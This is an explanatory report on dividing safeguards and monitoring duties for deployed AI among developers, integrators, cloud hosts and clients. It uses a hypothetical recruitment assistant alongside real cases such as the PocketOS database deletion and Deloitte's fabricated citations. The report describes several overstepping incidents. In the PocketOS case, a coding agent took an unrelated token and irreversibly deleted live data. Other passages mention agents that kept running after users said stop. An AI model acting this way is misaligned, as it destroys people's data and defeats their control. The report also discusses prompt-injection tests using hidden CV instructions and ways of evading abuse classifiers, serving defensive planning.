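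Approval therefore works best for a few irreversible actions. The recruitment assistant can score 40,000 applications without asking anyone, but before it sends a batch of rejections, it should show a recruiter how many people will receive one and wait for approval. Any review of individual applications that the developer's policy requires still applies.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small US company that provides reservation and payment software to car rental firms. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. Much of what is known comes from an account that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published on X on 25 April (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

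Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files. It needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete data. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the whole deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live data, and Crane says the backups stored in it disappeared too.

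Crane then asked the agent to explain. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken a rule against unrequested destructive actions. This "confession" received a lot of attention but is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* cautions that an AI system's reports about itself can be incomplete or misleading. The basic sequence of events is better supported, because Railway confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

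Crane and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, date the deletion to Friday 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies that it happened on Saturday. Friday is more likely, because Crane wrote on Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had been waiting for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then the rental firms were operating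 again, with large gaps in their records.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane, according to Leib. But Crane says he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply. If so, Railway began the recovery about two days after that alert.

Railway also announced on 1 May, in *Changelog #0288* (2026), that deletions through its API can now be undone for 48 hours. Deletions made by hand on its website already had that delay. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make clearer how much access each token gives.

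Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Cursor has since changed its product, though its changelog doesn't mention PocketOS. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, classifier review became the recommended default on 29 May. Since 1 October, users can also make the agent ask before it reads files outside the project, but they have to turn this setting on.

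### What each company could have done

In this chain, Anthropic was the developer, Cursor the integrator and PocketOS the client. Railway hosted the database rather than the model, so it was not a cloud platform in the sense used for the recruitment assistant.

| Company | To prevent the deletion | To limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Train the model to stop and ask when a login fails, instead of looking for another token | Very little, as it had no control over the database |
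| Cursor | Keep the agent away from files unrelated to its task, and require approval for commands that delete remote data | Very little once the command had run |
| Railway | Offer tokens limited to one kind of action, and ask for a confirmation that an agent cannot give | Delay every deletion, keep backups apart from the data, and tell the customer quickly whether recovery is possible |
| PocketOS | Keep the token off the computer or choose a narrower one, and leave command approval switched on | Store a recent copy with another company and practise restoring it |

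### Testing the founder's case against his suppliers

Crane blamed Railway most, but he also blamed Cursor. His company had paid for the best model available and written safety rules into its project, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. When a critic said he was blaming everyone except PocketOS, Crane compared his suppliers to a carmaker that sells nonexistent airbags. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that he also conceded, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer".

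His strongest complaint is about the missing delay. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same API command and lost live data (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). That customer described the mistake as their own, so this kind of loss can happen without an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour delay applied only on the website. Railway therefore knew of the gap but closed it only after PocketOS's loss became public. Cooper said the improvements were already in development.

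Responsibility for the token is more evenly divided. Crane says Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do, and that every token had full access. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Railway's narrower tokens limit access to one workspace, project or environment, while Crane wanted limits on what actions a token allowed. If PocketOS needed to manage domains in its live environment, even a token restricted to that environment might have allowed the agent to delete the database. Leaving any such token in a file the agent could read was still a risk.

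It's hard to judge Cursor because Crane's post doesn't say whether PocketOS required approval for terminal commands or whether somebody approved this one. Cursor's *Agent Security*, which describes its default settings at around that time, says that terminal commands need approval but reading files doesn't. If PocketOS had switched approval off, the airbag comparison fails, because Cursor supplied the safeguard and PocketOS disabled it. If approval was on and the command ran without it, Cursor's product failed. Crane cites earlier cases in which Cursor's agent kept running commands after users told it to stop, so a failure of this kind is plausible.

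Anthropic also had some warning. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's tests, it noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" but judged it not serious enough to affect the release. Its article on Claude Code describes an agent that met a login error and began searching files for other tokens, much like what happened at PocketOS. The system card was public, so Cursor could have anticipated this behaviour too.

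Newer models still make such mistakes. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware) reports one case. In another, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, 2026). A client should not expect a better model to replace the other safeguards.

Crane's case is weakest on backups. He acknowledges that Railway's documentation said wiping a volume deletes all its backups, though he calls the statement buried. A company whose customers can't operate without its software should have checked this and kept its own copy somewhere else. A daily copy would have reduced the gap from three months to one day, whatever the agent, Cursor or Railway did.

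Railway was therefore mainly at fault for making a single command irreversible, and PocketOS for having no recent copy of its own. Both faults were easy to correct, and correcting either would have prevented most of the harm. How they divide the cost depends on their contracts.

### Assigning safeguards in advance

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has published a scheme for settling such questions before an incident. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and requires exactly one accountable party for each activity. These layers group the parts of a system by who supplies or runs them, so they differ from the six kinds of safeguard described above. CoSAI illustrates the scheme with a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The same division fits the CV with the hidden instruction:

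| CoSAI's layer | Accountable company | Its task |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Employer | Decide what the assistant may do without a recruiter, and prepare for a leak |
| Information | Employer | Classify applicants' data and decide which records the assistant may open |
| Application | Consultancy | Check incoming CVs, enforce the limits on access, and leave out tools the assistant doesn't need |
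| Platform | Cloud platform | Keep each customer's data and processes separate |
| Model | Developer | Make the model harder to manipulate and document its known weaknesses |

If the leak still happened, the companies could ask which of these safeguards had failed and who had to repair it. Responsibility also shifts from users towards integrators and the makers of agent software as a system becomes more autonomous, according to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026). When the assistant only ranks applications, recruiters can catch some of its errors. If it also sends rejections, the consultancy has to build a reliable approval step, and the employer has to decide when the assistant must use it.

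Making one party accountable for each job prevents companies from each assuming that another has done it, but only if they divide the jobs finely enough. At PocketOS, "token security" would have been too broad to assign to one company, because Railway designed the tokens, PocketOS chose and stored one, and Cursor determined which files its agent could read. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) can help companies make finer divisions, because it lists 243 control objectives and has separate guidance for five roles, from model provider to AI customer. It is a more useful checklist than CoSAI's five layers, but a small employer would need help to work through it.

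CoSAI's scheme also has a gap. Its eight roles cover those who supply, build, govern or use an AI system, but none clearly fits Railway, which in the PocketOS case only hosted the database that the agent deleted. Yet Railway could have prevented the loss more easily than Anthropic.

The consultancy and the employer should therefore add to their list every outside system that the assistant can change. The most important is probably the employer's applicant database, which may belong to a software company that doesn't know about the assistant. Before connecting the two, the employer should ask that company whether it can reverse a mass deletion and how quickly, and then test the recovery process with dummy records.

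## Checking a consultancy's work before relying on it

A consultancy may either build an AI system that the client then runs, such as the recruitment assistant, or use a model to produce work that the client relies on, such as a report. In the second case, the client may not know that a model was involved.

A client can test a finished system by giving it realistic cases and checking the output. To check a report, someone has to open the sources, redo the calculations and ask how the consultancy used AI. The client should do these checks before it accepts the work and makes the final payment. An Australian government department had already paid when it learned from a journalist about errors in a consultancy's report.

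### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with legislation and policy. Its 237-page final report is dated 4 July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the Deloitte report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field, so he concluded that an AI had probably invented it, and he alerted the media (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

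The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released emails containing a list of suspect references that a journalist had sent it on 22 August. Crawford had confirmed that two books cited under her name did not exist. Deloitte's report cited one of them on five pages. An article by another academic also seemed to be invented. The fourth reference gave a real article a false title, which made the error harder to catch. According to the journalist, Deloitte had used the article to justify a principle of software design, but it argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

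Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) has published. Just before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Completing citations this way is risky because a model that doesn't have the real title or page number may make up a plausible one. The staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

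The department replied on 8 September that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never told it that AI caused them. Deloitte admitted that its staff had also broken the firm's policy on telling clients about AI use. The department demanded the final instalment back, and Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the fee.

### Who had to check the citations

The corrected report, published on 3 October, disclosed the use of AI for the first time. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), it mentioned a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that the department had licensed and hosted on its own Microsoft Azure account. A reader could easily conclude that the client's own tool had invented the references.

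Deloitte describes this differently in its letter. The department had agreed to that tool only for analysing code. For the citations and the court case, Deloitte's staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, a platform based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o that Deloitte runs in its private cloud. Deloitte doesn't say in the letter whose ChatGPT account they used, but the department's consent covered neither task.

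Even if the department's tool had produced every false reference, Deloitte would still have been responsible for checking them. A client that hosts a tool controls where its data go and which model runs, but the consultants decide what to ask the model and which of its answers to put in the report. The department was also paying Deloitte for independent assurance. In a letter of apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

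### Whether the findings stood

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. This is plausible for the technical findings about software, which can be correct even if a footnote is false. Most of the false references apparently entered while staff were formatting text they had already written.

Rudge disagreed, and TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* quotes him as saying that nobody can trust the recommendations when the report's foundation is "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert". His objection is strongest for the legal parts of the report, where judgments and scholarship are the evidence. The public has little besides Deloitte's assurance that the findings still hold, because Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review. That review apparently missed some errors. The department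 replaced the report with another corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

A client that finds false references in a consultancy's report should ask the consultancy to list the evidence for each recommendation. The client can then cross out the false references and see which recommendations still have support.

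### Canada, Western Australia and Wellington

On 22 November 2025, the Canadian news outlet The Independent reported false citations in a 526-page Deloitte report on health staffing, for which Newfoundland and Labrador had paid almost C$1.6 million. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes invented papers and real researchers credited with work they had not done. Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and had used AI only to support "a small number of research citations". This defence is weaker than the Australian one, because the report based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on some of the invented papers.

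The province then relied on Deloitte again. Internal emails show that the firm helped write the government's response to the reporting, according to *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026).

In October 2026, errors came to light in a study of merging three universities, for which Western Australia had paid Deloitte A$166,000. The report disclosed that Deloitte had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread, but it still cited sources that do not exist. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the discovery to a Reddit post. The Guardian then found wrong sums in the appendix, including two costs that add up to A$659 million but were totalled as A$399 million. Nobody has established whether AI caused the wrong sums, but checking them in a spreadsheet would have caught them. The state wants a refund,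 though it says it has been told that the errors don't change the findings.

Wellington's case is more disputed. The city's mayor, Andrew Little, says AI wrote "large chunks" of a NZ$435,000 Deloitte report on council staffing, which counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by $21.5 million. *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026) adds that Deloitte warned in the fine print against relying on the report for decisions. A client should look for such a warning before accepting a report, and refuse to pay the full fee if there is one.

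Other firms have had the same problem as Deloitte. KPMG withdrew a report on AI after UBS, the UK's National Health Service and others disputed what it said about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). PwC published four reports with false footnotes. The KPMG and PwC reports were the firms' own publications, so no client had paid for them.

### What governments changed in their contracts

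Governments responded mainly by making suppliers disclose their use of AI. Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates ten days after the story broke and added more safeguards in January 2026. Bidders must now declare every intended or potential use of AI, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. The province can audit that use, refuse it or have AI functions switched off. Canada's federal purchasing department also requires suppliers to disclose AI use in advance.

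In Australia, new templates from the Department of Finance require each agency to choose whether to allow AI. If an agency allows it, the consultancy must describe the tools it plans to use, use only those the agency approves, check their outputs and keep detailed records. The government also planned a clause making consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used", according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The department's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns that banning AI may make the work slower and more expensive.

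Disclosure would not have prevented most of these errors. Western Australia had disclosure and still published false references. In the 2025 case, Deloitte's staff ignored the firm's own disclosure policy, and they might also have ignored a contract term. HR Reporter's *AI vendors and consultants* points out that clients can see little of what individual consultants do with AI. University of Toronto professor Ebrahim Bagheri advises clients to assume that consultants use it.

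The duty to keep records is more useful, because the client can ask who opened each source and when. If the consultancy can't answer for some sources, the client knows to check those first.

### How many references to check

Suppose the consultancy in the recruitment case also delivers a report that justifies its scoring criteria with 1,000 references to research and employment law, and that 3% of them are false. The employer picks 100 at random and looks them up. Each has a 97% chance of being genuine, so the chance of finding at least one false reference is about

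1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

The exact figure is nearer 96%, because the employer doesn't draw the same reference twice. At five minutes per reference, the check takes a little over eight hours. If the employer finds one false reference, the best estimate is that the whole report contains about ten. The employer should then send the report back for the consultancy to check every reference at its own expense.

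A sample with no false references is less conclusive. If only three of the 1,000 references were false, a sample of 100 would miss all three about 73% of the time, and one of them might be the court ruling that the main recommendation depends on. The employer should therefore check every quotation and every source behind a recommendation, and sample only the rest.

Whoever checks the work has to confirm that each source exists and read the relevant passage. Searching a library database can reveal an invented book in seconds, but it won't show that a real article argues something other than what it is cited for, as with the fourth reference on the journalist's list.

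### Acceptance tests for the recruitment assistant

The assistant itself needs different tests. The employer and the consultancy should agree before work starts on what the tests will be and which results would count as failure. The employer should choose the test CVs itself and keep them secret until the day of the test, since a consultancy that has seen them can adjust the assistant's instructions to pass.

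| What to test | How | When to refuse acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Career breaks | Submit 200 pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year break | The CV with the break scores lower in 115 pairs or more |
| Invented facts | Compare 100 of the assistant's explanations, chosen at random, with the CVs | An explanation mentions a job or qualification that isn't in the CV |
| Missing scores | Submit CVs that mention drugs, weapons or crime for legitimate reasons | An applicant drops out of the ranking without a warning to the recruiter |
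| Hidden instructions | Submit 20 CVs with commands in white text | The assistant follows any of them |
| Approval | Try to send rejections without a recruiter's consent | A rejection goes out |

The threshold in the first row is a number that chance alone would rarely produce. If the break made no difference and there were no ties, the CV with the break would score lower in about 100 of the 200 pairs, and in 115 or more only about 2% of the time. The employer should also look at how far the CVs fall, because losing one place among 40,000 matters much less than dropping out of the top tenth.

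The arithmetic is the same for the explanations as for the references. A 3% error rate would affect 1,200 applicants a year, and checking a sample of 100 would reveal the problem about 95% of the time. The large number of applications hardly changes this, so the employer doesn't need a bigger sample than it did for the report.

Tests are easier to enforce if payment depends on them. The Australian guide recommends linking payments to milestones. The employer could hold back €120,000, a fifth of the consultancy's fee, until the assistant passes. The Australian department was supposed to make its last payment only for a report of professional quality, but it paid before anyone had checked the references.

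### Consultancies that are partners of the developer

A failed test may mean that the model is unsuitable, and a consultancy with a stake in the model's sales has a reason to play this down. Some consultancies have a clearer stake than others. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership that made Claude available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff, as Paoli reported. This may create some loyalty to Claude, but using a model isn't the same as earning money when clients buy it. McKinsey and Capgemini have a more direct interest in sales because they are investors in OpenAI's deployment company.

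A consultancy can reply that a partnership gives its engineers training and direct help from the developer, which should lead to a better product. This is a fair point, especially when a fault lies inside the model. A consultancy with several partnerships can add that it has little reason to favour one developer. But even a firm that partners with every large developer earns more when the client buys an AI system than when the client decides it doesn't need one.

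The Australian government's consultancy panel is meant to supply "professional, independent, expert advice", and a private client usually expects the same. Before signing, the employer should ask the consultancy which developers it has agreements with and whether it receives commissions, discounts or investment returns that depend on sales. The employer can also require the consultancy to run the 200 pairs of CVs through a competing model and hand over both sets of raw scores. If the consultancy has a financial stake in the model, the employer should run the acceptance tests itself or pay a firm without such ties to run them.

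## Monitoring for misuse after launch

An acceptance test can show that the assistant works, but not what recruiters will ask of it later. Suppose that three months after launch, one recruiter starts asking the assistant which applicants probably have young children, so that she can reject them.

If the developer sees prompts at all, it sees an odd question among millions. It doesn't know who asked, or whether that person wants to reject applicants who are parents or to check that nobody else is rejecting them. The consultancy can see that one account has asked the question 60 times in a month, and the employer can see that the recruiter who asked it has stopped interviewing people who took parental leave.

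### How the access route changes the view

When a company buys directly from the developer on ordinary terms, the developer can screen each prompt as it arrives and review stored prompts later. When the company buys through a cloud platform, the platform usually does both. Microsoft, for example, does not give OpenAI access to prompts sent to OpenAI's models on its platform.

But the arrangement can differ between models on the same platform. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site, Anthropic runs Claude for Microsoft's customers and processes their prompts, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. The consultancy therefore has to ask who runs the model it wants, as well as who sells it.

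Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the supplier stores none of their prompts or outputs. Software can still check each request as it passes, but it can't compare the request with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of misuse that these checks miss. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works, and a spying or extortion campaign may become visible only across many requests.

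If the employer runs downloaded weights on its own machines, no outside company screens how the model is used, so the employer has to do all the monitoring itself or pay the consultancy to do it.

### Abuse monitoring at OpenAI and Microsoft

In abuse monitoring, a developer or cloud platform screens prompts and outputs for signs of misuse. By default, OpenAI logs almost all use of its models through its API. The logs may contain prompts, outputs and the results of automatic classifiers. OpenAI deletes them within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them longer or it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

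Microsoft describes a longer process for monitoring the OpenAI models on its platform. Classifiers score prompts and outputs for harmful content, and another system looks for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around the safeguards. An AI model then checks a sample of what these systems flagged. If the result is too uncertain, a Microsoft employee may read the content. For models running in the European Economic Area, that employee works there too. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse, and usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem before suspending access.

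A third route to OpenAI's models is through AWS, whose rules appear in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The same model therefore comes with three different kinds of monitoring:

| | From OpenAI | From Microsoft | From AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller stores to detect abuse | Logs of almost all use | Content that its staff may need to review | Content that a classifier has flagged |
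| For how long | Normally up to 30 days | Its privacy documentation states no period | Up to 30 days |
| Who reviews it | OpenAI's software and sometimes its staff | Software first, then staff if necessary | Software |
| Who can opt out | Customers that OpenAI approves | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Eligible customers that ask their account team |

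AWS's storage rule does not cover OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights are public. An attacker who would have to evade the classifiers on a newer model can instead use a gpt-oss model with less scrutiny, or download one and run it without any scrutiny.

These systems are unlikely to catch the recruiter. They look for breaches of the seller's policies and focus most on severe harm. OpenAI says it currently blocks individual users for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A polite question about applicants' children resembles ordinary HR work, so the consultancy and the employer have to look for this kind of misuse themselves, whatever the developer does.

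### What a customer takes on by opting out

OpenAI offers two main ways to keep content out of its abuse logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring does only that, while Zero Data Retention also stops some of OpenAI's services from saving conversations for later use. With either option, the customer becomes responsible for making its users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires.

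The consultancy would then need its own filter, someone to read the alerts and a way to suspend a recruiter's account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that companies have users log in, give them an easy way to report problems and assign a person to read the reports. OpenAI also offers a free moderation tool, which can detect sexual or violent text but not violations of the employer's hiring rules.

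A European employer's demand for local data storage can create these duties without either company realizing it. OpenAI lets customers store data in Europe only if they use one of its modified monitoring arrangements, which include the two opt-outs. If the employer insists on European storage and the consultancy chooses an opt-out to provide it, the consultancy also agrees to monitor the recruiters for misuse.

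OpenAI may still store some data from customers who opt out. It keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some features, such as stored files, aren't covered by the zero-retention promise. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's opt-out for particular models after giving written notice. In the strictest version of this withdrawal, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read flagged content.

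Microsoft keeps its automatic checks running for customers who opt out of human review, but warns that detection "may be less accurate" without it. If the checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Some advanced models may have stricter conditions for opting out.

AWS holds customers responsible for what their end users put into a model and generate with it, whether or not they have opted out. When AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. If that address belongs to an engineer who has left the consultancy, the email could go unread and the recruitment assistant could stop working.

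### Acting on one user instead of a whole product

All requests from a product normally reach the developer through the integrator's account. If the developer can't tell the users apart, it may have to suspend the whole account, as OpenAI did with FoloToy's. The integrator can give the developer another option by attaching a user identifier to each request. This code stands for one person, so the developer can recognise that person's requests without knowing their name. OpenAI recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, which means using a formula to turn it into a fixed string of characters.

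OpenAI may first delay a user's answers while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its policies, it blocks only that user's identifier. If an organisation's requests repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI recommends user identifiers but doesn't require them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers, warns that requests without an identifier all share one identity, so a block caused by one user can affect the customer's whole account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as developers that now accept identifiers.

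The consultancy has to choose the codes carefully, because OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock one. If everyone at an employer shares a code, one recruiter could get all her colleagues blocked permanently. Even if each recruiter has her own code, an innocent one could be blocked if a filter attributes dangerous text hidden in a CV to her. The consultancy can reduce this risk by giving each application its own code when the assistant scores CVs automatically, and using recruiters' codes only for questions they type. It also has to stop a blocked recruiter from opening a second account, since OpenAI would treat the new code as a new person.

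A hashed email address can still identify a person, because anyone with a list of the employer's addresses can hash each one and compare the results. A random code is safer if the consultancy itself keeps the list that matches codes to names.

### Who should review the flags

Misuse is rare, so even a good filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a product handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are misuse. The filter catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

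0.9 × 100 = 90 real cases

0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The filter flags about 1,090 conversations, of which roughly one in twelve involves real misuse, and misses ten cases. One person would need about 91 hours to read the flagged conversations at five minutes each.

A second automatic check, like Microsoft's, leaves fewer cases to read. If it confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, 81 real cases and 50 false alarms remain. Reading them takes about 11 hours, but 19 of the original 100 real cases are now missed.

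Grouping the flags by user can help more than a better filter. Suppose five people account for all the misuse, with 20 conversations each. The filter would flag about 18 conversations from each. An innocent user with 20 conversations would average 0.02 flags, so the five would stand out. This works only if the reviewing company has user identifiers and keeps flags long enough to count them. It wouldn't help against someone who misuses the product once.

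If the developer reviewed every flag, its staff would read eleven innocent conversations for each real case, and often couldn't tell which was which. The consultancy is a better first reviewer because it knows what the assistant is for and can see each account's history. When the answer depends on a recruiter's reasons, the employer should have someone outside the recruitment team decide. The workload is small, at about 44 flags a year for the employer if each of the 40,000 applications counts as one conversation and the rates are the same.

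A single client sees too few cases to recognise a campaign against many companies. Flags about cyberattacks or weapons should therefore go to the developer or the cloud platform as well as the client, because they can compare flags across customers. A client also shouldn't be the only reviewer of misuse that its own managers may have ordered.

### Logs and monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act divides logging and monitoring between the legal provider and the legal deployer, so the division again depends on whose name the assistant carries:

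| Article | Duty | Consultancy's product | Under the employer's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Consultancy | Employer |
| 19 | Keep the logs the provider controls | Consultancy | Employer |
| 26 | Monitor the system in use and keep the logs the deployer controls | Employer | Employer |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance and compliance throughout the system's life | Consultancy | Employer |

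Both the provider and the deployer must keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the privacy association IAPP. Data protection law may shorten that period. IAPP finds that most mid-sized companies have rules on how long to keep records, but often can't prove that the rules cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

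The consultancy can't rely on the developer's abuse logs to meet its record-keeping duty under the Act. OpenAI keeps these logs for its own enforcement and normally deletes them after 30 days, while the Act sets a minimum of six months. The consultancy therefore has to record the assistant's activity itself, whether it accepts OpenAI's monitoring or has an agreement that OpenAI stores nothing.

Under Article 72, the provider must follow a plan for monitoring how its system performs after launch. Schnurr notes that the data may come from deployers or other sources. Because the employer's monitoring follows the provider's instructions for use, the consultancy could ask the employer to compare each recruiter's interview invitations with the assistant's ranking every month. That check might reveal the recruiter who rejects parents, which a general request to "monitor performance" probably would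 not. If the monitoring uncovers a serious incident, separate reporting deadlines begin.

Companies further up the chain have lighter duties under the Act. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that developers have monitoring duties after launch only if their models pose systemic risk. The developer in the recruitment case probably has these duties, because its training run was five times the size at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the duties concern large-scale harm, and one employer's treatment of parents is very unlikely to qualify.

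Meyers and colleagues also argue that the Act barely considers cloud platforms, although these could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project, so the argument doesn't simply serve its backers. The gap is real because, on Bedrock, AWS may be the only company besides the customer that can see prompts, yet the Act gives it no monitoring duty under these four articles unless it is also a provider or deployer.

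### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 had used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. In May, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It had also said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

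Microsoft opened a new review after the Guardian's report. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and had not looked at the customer's content because of the company's privacy commitments. The records supported parts of the reporting, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

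Microsoft could therefore see how much the customer stored and which services it used, but had to learn from journalists what the customer was using them for. The abuse monitoring described above would have helped little, because it examines what customers send to AI models, not the files they store.

Microsoft had its billing and usage records all along, so it could have asked questions earlier. But the volume of data alone is weak evidence of misuse. A backup of satellite images can also fill a data centre, and a customer that is breaking the rules can lie about what it stores. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted. As with FoloToy, the supplier could withdraw its own service but couldn't stop the activity.

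Microsoft could have enforced its rules better by reading its customers' files, but few hospitals, banks or governments would accept a supplier that did so. A more modest measure is to write a high-risk customer's stated purpose into the contract and require an independent audit if usage changes sharply. The auditor could examine the content without passing it to Microsoft.

### Privacy against detection

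The same conflict now affects ordinary business customers. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's storage requirement for its most capable models applies on every platform, not only on AWS, with temporary exceptions for eligible customers. On AWS, these exceptions end on 31 December 2026. OpenAI objects in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that such requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve.

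The employer has this problem too. Its applicants sent their CVs to get a job and never agreed to let a software company's staff read them. But the applicants also benefit if somebody notices a recruiter rejecting parents or an intruder copying their addresses.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems that search customers' conversations for patterns of misuse without showing the content to their own staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing its version, Private Safety Processing, with early customers in August. Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. In both, the customer can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, and the developer's software scans them.

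OpenAI and Anthropic differ in who gets the alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse, while the customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the conversation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes sending the flags directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

Anthropic's design suits cases where the customer is a victim, because a company whose credentials have been stolen wants to know about it and can quickly check whether its own staff sent the requests. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the preceding months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of it involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of business customers, so an outsider's requests came through a legitimate company's account. Anthropic named no companies and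 gave no numbers.

The design is much weaker if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, as the Guardian alleged of the Israeli unit, because the flags would go to the organisation under suspicion. Anthropic says its usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply to customers for whom it stores nothing, but a classifier that checks one request at a time misses the patterns across requests that storage is meant to reveal.

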